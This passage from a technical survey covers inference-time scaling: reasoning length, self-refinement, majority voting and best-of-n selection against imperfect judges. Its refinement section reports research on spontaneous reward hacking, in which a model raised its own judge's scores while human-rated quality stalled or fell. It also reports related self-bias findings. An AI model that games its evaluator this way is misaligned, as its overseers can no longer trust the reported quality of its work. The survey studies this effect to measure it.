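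Zhao and colleagues express the limit mathematically. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question with $m$ equally likely candidates, and let $I$ be the information about $A$ stored in the trained model. Whatever the model writes, it writes from what it has stored, so its final answer cannot contain more information about $A$ than $I$. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

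$$\Pr[\text{error}] \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

If a model has 1,000 candidate answers and no stored information about which is right, it must be wrong at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since pure guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. If the model has stored half of the information needed to identify the answer, the bound falls to about 40%.

The bound limits accuracy but does not imply that longer reasoning will add wrong answers. It also allows reasoning to help when a model has stored facts that it can't readily recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, showed that this happens often. They gave simple factual questions to three models that can answer with or without reasoning. With reasoning, the models reached right answers that they almost never produced without it, even in 100 attempts.

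Part of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and the model scored 26.2% on a version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. This benefit also peaked, growing up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and shrinking at 4,096 and beyond. Filler contains no misleading cues, so length alone must be able to do some harm, at least when the text is so unlike normal reasoning.

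The rest of the benefit comes from related facts that the model recalls as it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the others in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain.

Recalling related facts does harm when the model invents them. Traces that contained false facts were much more likely to end in a wrong answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) tested the influence of earlier text more directly by having the model redo a faulty step without the reasoning before it. In nearly 70% of the hallucinations it examined, the model then got the fact right, so those errors came from the earlier text and not from missing information.

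Access to outside evidence can reverse the effect of longer reasoning, as the example students did for grade prediction. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions that require finding obscure documents. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

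A model can also fail to extract information that is plainly visible. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave models 85 visual puzzles, such as following a rope through a tangle, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and 10.6% at the highest effort setting, which cost nearly 100 times as much per puzzle. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its score, but it solved 50.6% of the puzzles when it could write and run its own image-analysis code.

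On two tasks that involve locating the differences between two pictures, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the differences without reasoning and all of them at medium effort and above. At those levels, it also stopped reporting differences that were not there. Unlike GPT-5-mini on factual questions, GPT-5.5 did not become bolder with more reasoning on these puzzles.

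## Repeated revision by the model itself

In self-refinement, language models criticise and rewrite a finished draft, whereas in the experiments so far they did their extra work before giving an answer.

### The loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) described the standard version in *Self-Refine*. The model writes a draft, then criticises it using examples that show it how to point to specific phrases and suggest specific changes. It then rewrites the draft with all its earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing to improve or reaches a limit, which was four rounds in their tests.

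The criticism can also come from another model, a person, or a tool, such as one that runs a program on test cases. This outside criticism can contain information that the model lacks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call revision without it "intrinsic self-correction". In that case, the model has only the knowledge it used to write the draft.

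### Early gains and the answer key

Madaan and his co-authors tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and revision improved the results on all of them except mathematics. In one task, the model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words. The three models' average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round of revision, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

The largest gain was in writing dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. The two scores add up to 100 because a judge, also GPT-4, chose between the first reply and the revised one, so a score of 50 would have meant no preference.

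In mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points from revising its own answers. ChatGPT approved 94% of its solutions although about a quarter were wrong, so it flagged at most about a quarter of the wrong ones. The gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

Other early studies had reported large gains in reasoning, but Huang and colleagues found that some had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. They reran the revision loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds, on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

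| | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

As with the "optimal length" of a reasoning trace, using the answer key keeps the revision loop from losing right answers but also rewards lucky guesses. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that crossed out each wrong answer and guessed among the rest would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two rounds and score 87.9%, nearly as high as the model scored by revising its answers.

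Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell sharply. Huang and his co-authors suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that asking the model to criticise its answer pushes it towards another option. The size of the drop varied with the wording of the request. After one round, Llama-2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another. None of the three prompts they tried produced a gain, though GPT-4-Turbo's smallest loss on GSM8K was one question in 200.

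They also found a flaw in the word-list test from *Self-Refine*. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly require every word on the list, but the request for criticism did. When they added the requirement to the first prompt, a single draft from GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words, compared with the 67.0% Madaan and colleagues reported after revision. Revising the better drafts lowered their score to 75.1%.

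### Finding errors and fixing them

Revision can fail because the model does not notice its errors or because it cannot fix them. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the drafts, $s$ the share of wrong drafts that the critic objects to, and $f$ the share of right drafts that it objects to. Let $q$ be the chance that a rewrite turns a wrong draft into a right one, and $k$ the chance that a rewrite of a right draft is still right. If the model rewrites only the drafts that the critic objects to, accuracy changes by

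$$\Delta = (1-a)\,s\,q - a\,f\,(1-k)$$

which splits each of the two flip rates used earlier into a part for detection and a part for repair. Suppose that all questions are equally hard and that a rewrite is as good as a fresh attempt, so that $q = k = a$. The formula then becomes

$$\Delta = a(1-a)(s-f)$$

In this case, revision helps whenever the critic objects to wrong drafts more often than to right ones. With $a = 0.6$, $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$, a round raises accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. But if having the wrong draft in context cuts $q$ from 0.6 to 0.2, a round with the same critic lowers accuracy by 0.8 points.

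### Self-bias

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how well models detect their own errors. They define self-bias as the average difference between the score $\hat\theta_i$ that a model gives its own output and the true score $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\big)$$

Six models translated 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English and revised them for ten rounds. In each round, the model listed the errors in its translation, which lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The procedure kept a revision only if it raised the model's own score. For the true score, the researchers automatically compared each translation with a reference translation and converted the result to the same scale. A graduate student also scored 50 of the Yoruba translations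 before and after the ten rounds.

| | Own score, first draft | Own score, round 10 | Human score, first draft | Human score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| Gemini | −8.9 | −0.7 | −17.3 | −18.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.6 | 0.0 | −22.2 | −21.9 |

According to the models' own scores, the translations became almost perfect. The student saw practically no change.

Some of the growth in self-bias comes from the loop's design, because accepting only revisions with higher scores would raise the model's score even if its scoring errors were random. In a separate test, LLaMA2-7B generated several translations and chose the one it scored highest. Its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. The flat human score is therefore more informative, because it shows that ten rounds of revision did not improve quality.

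The revisions did change the text, however, and the translations became more fluent with each round by another automatic measure. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but the rats still developed diabetes. GPT-4 raised its score for the sentence from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 for both the first and last versions.

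The models may favor their own style. When Xu and colleagues had them paraphrase another system's translations, the paraphrases were less accurate than the originals, but the models judged them to be better.

Revision worked better where errors were easy to spot. One experiment used a word-list task like the one in *Self-Refine*, but told GPT-3.5 in the first prompt to include every word. Only about 2% of first drafts did. The share rose to about 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. A model can find a missing word by checking the list, but it has to understand the Yoruba to find a mistranslation.

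### Contextual drag

A model may also recognise that a draft is wrong and still be influenced by it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 models problems, each with one or two wrong drafts. The models had to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then solve the problem. The researchers compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy on the same problems without a draft.

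The wrong solutions came from the three open-weight models that did best on each test, without their reasoning traces. The eight tests covered competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Cheng and her co-authors kept only problems that the three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and generated 16 answers to each. These are some of the results for 132 science questions from GPQA Diamond:

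| | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One, labelled wrong | One, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% | 44.1% | 54.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% | 64.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% | 54.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 20.5% | 38.2% | 45.3% |

On competition mathematics, most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points, though a few weak models did slightly better with wrong drafts on one of the four sets. GPT-5 and two Gemini models, tested only on mathematics, lost much less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on 13 AIME problems, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4% on 21 problems from HMMT, another competition. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of these problems even without a wrong draft, so harder ones might have shown a larger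 effect.

All these losses are measured against starting from scratch. Every draft was wrong, so gpt-oss-20b improved on the drafts by getting 16.9% of the science questions right, but it would have got 47.0% right starting from scratch. In a real revision loop, some drafts are right, and right drafts generally raised accuracy by a lot.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also ran a real loop with gpt-oss-20b, in which each attempt had the previous one in its prompt. Average accuracy over 16 such loops gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent attempts by the same model steadily improved. The model was among those with the worst contextual drag, so the decline may not be typical. On the 2025 HMMT problems, it solved 58.6% without a draft in its prompt and corrected only 20.5% of wrong drafts. At those rates, a round of revision lowers accuracy if it makes more than about one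 in seven correct drafts wrong.

In the number puzzle, the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each attempt has a tree structure, so the researchers measured how close two attempts were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, the wrong attempt (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4 is one change away from the solution (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote answers closer to it than models that had not, even when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas from the draft.

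Labeling the draft as wrong had mixed effects. On the science questions, the label recovered most of the loss for Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B. On all four sets of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b did worse with the label than without it, scoring 40.0% against 48.5% on HMMT 2025, for instance. Cheng and her co-authors conclude that outside feedback is not enough to eliminate the drag.

The researchers also looked only at attempts in which the model itself had correctly rejected the draft. On these attempts, the Nemotron models were nearly as accurate as they were without a draft, and sometimes more accurate. This selection favours good attempts, but gpt-oss-20b still did far worse than without a draft, so its problem is not just a failure to notice errors.

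Models seem better at recovering from mistakes inside their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the chains of thought of a range of open-weight models, which reliably corrected them. Zhou, Rong and Lin found the same when they inserted false corrections into reasoning traces. This may be because a finished solution gives the model a whole line of argument to follow, while a planted error is a single step that conflicts with the text around it.

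### Removing the drag

Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In the more successful version, the model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful. On the science questions, this filtering brought all five models in the table to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy without a draft. It was less reliable elsewhere: on HMMT 2025, gpt-oss-20b reached 45.8%, compared with 58.6% without a draft, while Nemotron-32B rose from 80.4% to 92.0%.

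Asking the model to repair the draft first worked less well, probably because the repair is subject to contextual drag too. Qwen3-32B scored 27.0% on the science questions with a repaired draft, lower than with the original. Both methods at least double the computation. Some of the benefit of filtering may come from the new strategy, which already begins a fresh attempt.

For the other remedy, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples taught it to reuse a draft it judged correct and otherwise start over. With one wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. On every set, accuracy remained lower than without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

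A simpler way to keep the old draft from making the next one worse is to leave it out of the prompt. The model then makes a series of independent attempts, and a majority vote can choose among them.

### Revision compared with majority voting

A revised answer takes several times as much computation as a single answer, so to judge it fairly, it should be compared with a vote that uses the same amount. Huang and colleagues did this for debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a debate with nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

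*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods, counting every token they generated, including criticism. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. No method was reliably better than a vote that used the same number of tokens. The vote did better in all 18 comparisons with methods in which the model inspected its own output, and reliably so in ten. Even with the largest model, rewriting answers was 3.6 to 10.1 points worse than the vote.

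One method, Reflexion, prompts the model to check its answer and retries only if the model marks it wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers right, so it never revised. Its good results for the amount of computation used came from single answers.

Results are less uniform with larger models. In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) tested three such models on 50 problems from Humanity's Last Exam and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They chose the numbers of revisions and votes so that costs were about equal, and averaged the results over three runs.

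| | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, single answer | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| One revision | 44.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| Repeated revision | 54.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, single answer | 81.3% | 86.7% | 98.7% |
| One revision | 76.0% | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| Repeated revision | 90.0% | 73.3% | 95.3% |

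Repeated revision helped Gemma on both tests and beat the vote by 9.3 points, or about five problems. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's programming score by 13.4 points. Each revision prompt included all earlier attempts, so contextual drag is a plausible cause of the drop, and the smaller gpt-oss model is very prone to it. The loop also never ran the programs, so the models had to find bugs by reading the code.

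Meng and Zhang also had the models read several independent answers and write a new one. This matched or beat repeated revision for every model on both tests, using a similar amount of computation. On Humanity's Last Exam, it also beat the vote for all three models. A model may therefore gain more from reading separate attempts than from revising one attempt repeatedly.

Revision can also come before a vote. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four small models each write eight solutions, revise each solution four times and then vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. The other three models gained 2.6 to 6.6 points.

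The two methods in this comparison have the same number of solutions but use different numbers of model calls. Each revision takes three calls, so the whole procedure takes 104, while the plain vote takes eight. Criticism also explains little of the gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% when Bilal and colleagues left out the criticism and had the model simply rework its solutions.

When copies of a model revise independently, they at least can't mislead each other. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared ten copies of a model that revised alone with ten that debated. For a Ministral model, the group that revised alone correctly answered 100 questions that the debating group got wrong. On 56 of those questions, most of the debating copies had the right answer in the first round.

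### Feedback that brings new information

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much outside feedback improves revision. Their benchmark, *RefineBench*, has 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. The researchers tested 34 models over five turns. Without feedback, the pass rate changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. When Claude Opus 4.1 was given a list of the requirements its last answer had missed, its pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

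This feedback revealed much of what a good answer contains, because the researchers had derived most of the checklists from reference answers. In another test, the model got the whole checklist after its first answer but had to work out what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, so it could find and fix most of its failings once it knew the requirements. Putting the requirements in the first prompt might have worked just as well, as it did in the word-list test.

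Models given only half of the checklist fixed the points in that half but made little progress on the rest. Revision without feedback did help in some cases. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to AIME problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

GPT-4 also corrected the sentence about the mice when it was given accurate feedback. Xu and colleagues used a program that compares a translation with the reference and reports the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to correct it. After two revisions, GPT-4's translation no longer reversed the statement about diabetes, and its score from human evaluation had risen from −11 to −1. Like an answer key, though, this program requires a correct translation in advance.

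Software tests and proof checkers can give new information without an answer key. A sound test never rejects a correct program, so $f$ is zero in the formula above. If the model stops as soon as its program passes, it cannot replace a correct program with a wrong one, although it may stop at a wrong program that passes the tests. A proof checker also prevents the model from stopping at a wrong proof, since it accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement. Error messages also help the model repair a program, because they show what went wrong when it ran.

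Criticism from another model is not guaranteed to improve an answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts the wrong answers that a second opinion corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong. On competition mathematics, letting another model override the majority vote could improve a weaker model's results, but the tests did not establish that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

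## Searching and refining against an imperfect judge

Generating more candidate answers can make a system's output worse, even if each candidate is as good as before. In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ answers to the same request, a judge scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and more candidates mean more chances for a badly overrated one to be selected.

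Overrating alone does not make the selected answers worse. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer among 10 answers then scores about 2.2 above average, half from quality and half from error. Among 1,000 answers, the top score is about 4.6 above average, again split equally, so the selected answer is better even though its score is more exaggerated.

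Quality falls only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse than those with slightly lower scores. This can happen when a judge relies on a feature that stops indicating quality at extreme values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

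### The best-of-n formulas

Measuring this effect with human raters would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences and used them as the judges. They then selected answers with a small judge and measured the true reward of those answers with the gold model.

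They measured the strength of selection by how far it moves the output from what the model would normally write. Rank all the answers the model could give by score, from 0 to 1. The rank $u$ of a random answer is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, while the rank of the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, is

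$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

provided that no two answers tie. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in true reward fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen here for illustration, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 candidates.

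| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 10 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0 | 0.19 | 1.40 | 4.02 | 5.91 | 10.00 |
| Gain in true reward | 0 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten candidates, and the decline is slow. Selection would become worse than taking a single answer only at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million candidates.

This is a historical fit to models of the GPT-3 generation. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so they were more robust to selection. Using a larger model to write the answers hardly changed the divergence at which true reward peaked. Because the gold model defined true reward, the experiment could not detect ways the gold model differs from what people want.

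Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the judge from 600 to 300,000. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that the gain from selection is at most

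$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\text{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain divergence, the second term sets the limit, and only more training data can raise it.

In the experiments, the best true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels. For the smallest judge, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. With either form, the best true reward rises very slowly with more data.

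### When newer judges fail

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which judges can produce a decline. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at score rank $u$. The average quality of the best of $N$ is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,Nu^{N-1}\,du$$

With 64 candidates, nearly half the winners come from the top 1% of the judge's scores, so a flaw in that range can ruin the results while barely changing the judge's average accuracy. $V$ can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and $V$ cannot have more turning points than $Q$.

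If the judge's errors are independent of quality, their distribution determines what happens with very many candidates. If the errors follow a bell curve, the quality of the selected answer keeps rising. If huge errors are relatively common, a very high score eventually becomes almost useless as evidence of quality, and the selected answer is no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the errors instead vary most for poor answers, because the highest scores then go mainly to those answers.

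Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Accuracy first rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about $n^*$ candidates, where

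$$\log n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c$ is 1, $n^*$ is about 7 when $\sigma_w$ is 1.5 and about 3,000 when it is 1.25. A judge that is certain to fail eventually could therefore still be safe at any amount of computation a user would pay for.

This may explain why Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers often had more variable scores, while Gui and colleagues found few actual declines. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with up to 32 candidates per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved a programming benchmark, MBPP+. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the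 second candidate on, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

These results don't contradict the older ones, because a test that stops at 32 candidates would not show a peak at 150. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 candidates, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four judges when they saw both the question and the answer. With one of these judges, accuracy did decline when the judge saw only the answer, peaking at four candidates and then falling by 6 points. But there was no clear decline when the researchers hid the question and kept the usual format, so the unusual format may have caused the decline.

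The simplest way to limit the damage is to cap the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues chose caps using half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps added 9.2 points in the six bad combinations but only 0.85 points on average across all 65. Choosing caps this way requires questions with known answers. A judge's ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their new measure at predicting where caps would help.

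Yano and colleagues estimate $n^*$ without known answers. While the model is still generating candidates, their method fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents right answers, and stops once the number of candidates passes the estimate. The method saved computation and improved accuracy on datasets where extra candidates did harm, but it did not improve accuracy on others. It would fail if the judge generally gave wrong answers higher scores.

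Another approach, pessimistic selection, discounts scores that may be unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses it for the case where answer quality follows a bell curve. Even with a perfect judge, the best of $N$ answers is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 candidates adds only about 0.2 standard deviations, so stopping a little early sacrifices little quality.

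### Judges that accept wrong answers

Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and either accept or reject it. A system can keep generating programs until one passes, but most tests sometimes accept an incorrect program.

Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is right, $\tau$ the chance that the judge accepts a right one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). The chance that any one candidate passes is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of submitting a right answer after up to $N$ candidates is

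$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction in front is the share of passing candidates that are correct, which does not depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model is correct 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. With 100 attempts, the model has a 99.4% chance of writing at least one correct program, but only a 34.5% chance of submitting one. A model that is correct 40% of the time would do better with a single attempt.

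Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this with real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using a set of programming tasks called HumanEval. They used its original tests as the judge and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers from a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

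Weaker models were worse off because a larger share of their passing programs was wrong. Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models write them. Both can be true because stronger models make fewer mistakes, though their mistakes may be harder to spot.

False positives limit accuracy, but they do not make it fall as attempts are added, because $S_N$ counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. If a wrong answer is worse than none, as with a bug in working software, the average score can rise and then fall. Suppose a right program scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and returning no program scores 0, and the tests again accept 10% of wrong programs. The model is right 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 2% of the time on the other half. The average score is 0.35 with one attempt, 0.39 with two, 0.37 with three and 0.24 with ten. After two attempts,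 nearly all the easy tasks have a program that passed, so further attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is usually wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues measured such peaks in four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. With larger penalties for wrong programs, it was sometimes best not to try at all. The false-positive rate rose much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

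Adding judges does not always help, because different judges may make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models. Suppose each judge accepts right answers 90% of the time. Suppose also that 40% of wrong answers are plausible, and that each judge accepts these 70% of the time and never accepts the rest. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of three raises the share of right answers accepted from 90% to 97.2%, a factor of 1.08. It raises the share of wrong answers accepted from 28% to 31.4%, a factor of 1.12, so accepted answers become slightly less reliable. Real judges behaved this way on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

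### Refinement towards a judge's score

Best-of-n selection can only pick from what a model would ordinarily write. In a refinement loop, the model also reads the judge's comments and can learn from them how to get a higher score, within a single conversation and without further training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) demonstrated this with a language model that edited essays and, in a separate role as judge, rated them. The judge's ratings rose over the rounds, while human ratings of quality stalled or fell.

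Using one model for both roles may make the problem worse, since it can have the same blind spots as writer and as judge. Pan and colleagues found that the severity depended on the model's size and on whether writer and judge were given the same conversation history. Their result goes further than self-bias in translation, where the model's own scores rose but human scores barely changed. Keeping a revision only if its score improves doesn't prevent this, because the score no longer tracks quality.

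A judge's overall accuracy can also hide this weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Such a judge filters out few wrong answers, though it rarely rejects right ones.

### Searching over the starting noise of an image

Diffusion models benefit from selection too, because some starting noises lead to better pictures than others. Ma and colleagues found that using extra network evaluations to try different noises improved pictures well after adding denoising steps had stopped helping. In their first tests, they selected pictures by FID or another standard metric and then reported the same metric, so those gains show only that better pictures were available. Their later tests are more informative because they used separate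 judges.

They generated pictures for 200 varied prompts with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model that needs 30 evaluations per picture. A search budget of 2,880 evaluations allowed about 96 candidates per prompt. The judges were an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. A fourth judge averaged the rankings of the other three. The last column shows ratings from a language model that was not used to select pictures.

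| Judge used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Outside rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average ranking | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting pictures for either beauty or prompt match made them worse on the other. The outside rating still rose in every case, most with the averaged judge, so the overfitting was mild. Selecting for beauty did clear harm on a second benchmark, which checks whether objects have the right colours, textures and positions. It lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting with ImageReward raised the score to 0.736.

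Selection can also make a set of pictures worse as a whole, even if no individual picture gets worse. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues chose the pictures that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested category. As the search grew, the pictures became easier to recognise but less varied, which eventually worsens FID. Someone generating a dataset would notice the loss of variety, though an individual user might not.

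Searching more locally reduced this problem. One method tries small changes to the current noise and keeps the best. Another adds some noise back to half-finished pictures and selects among the resulting continuations. Both preserved more variety than choosing among entirely new noise samples, but they raised the judge's score less for the same amount of computation.

However, local search is not always safer. If the software can calculate which changes to a picture would raise its score, it can make those changes directly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, note that simple versions of this can produce adversarial pictures, which score well but look unlike anything in the training data. Repeatedly adding noise and removing it pulls the picture back towards what the model has learned. Choosing among finished pictures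 carries less of this risk, because the model could have produced any of them without the search.

### Exact judges

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so its false-positive rate $f$ is zero. In the formula for repeated attempts, the share of passing candidates that are right is then 1, and the chance of success becomes

$$S_N = 1-(1-\tau p)^N$$

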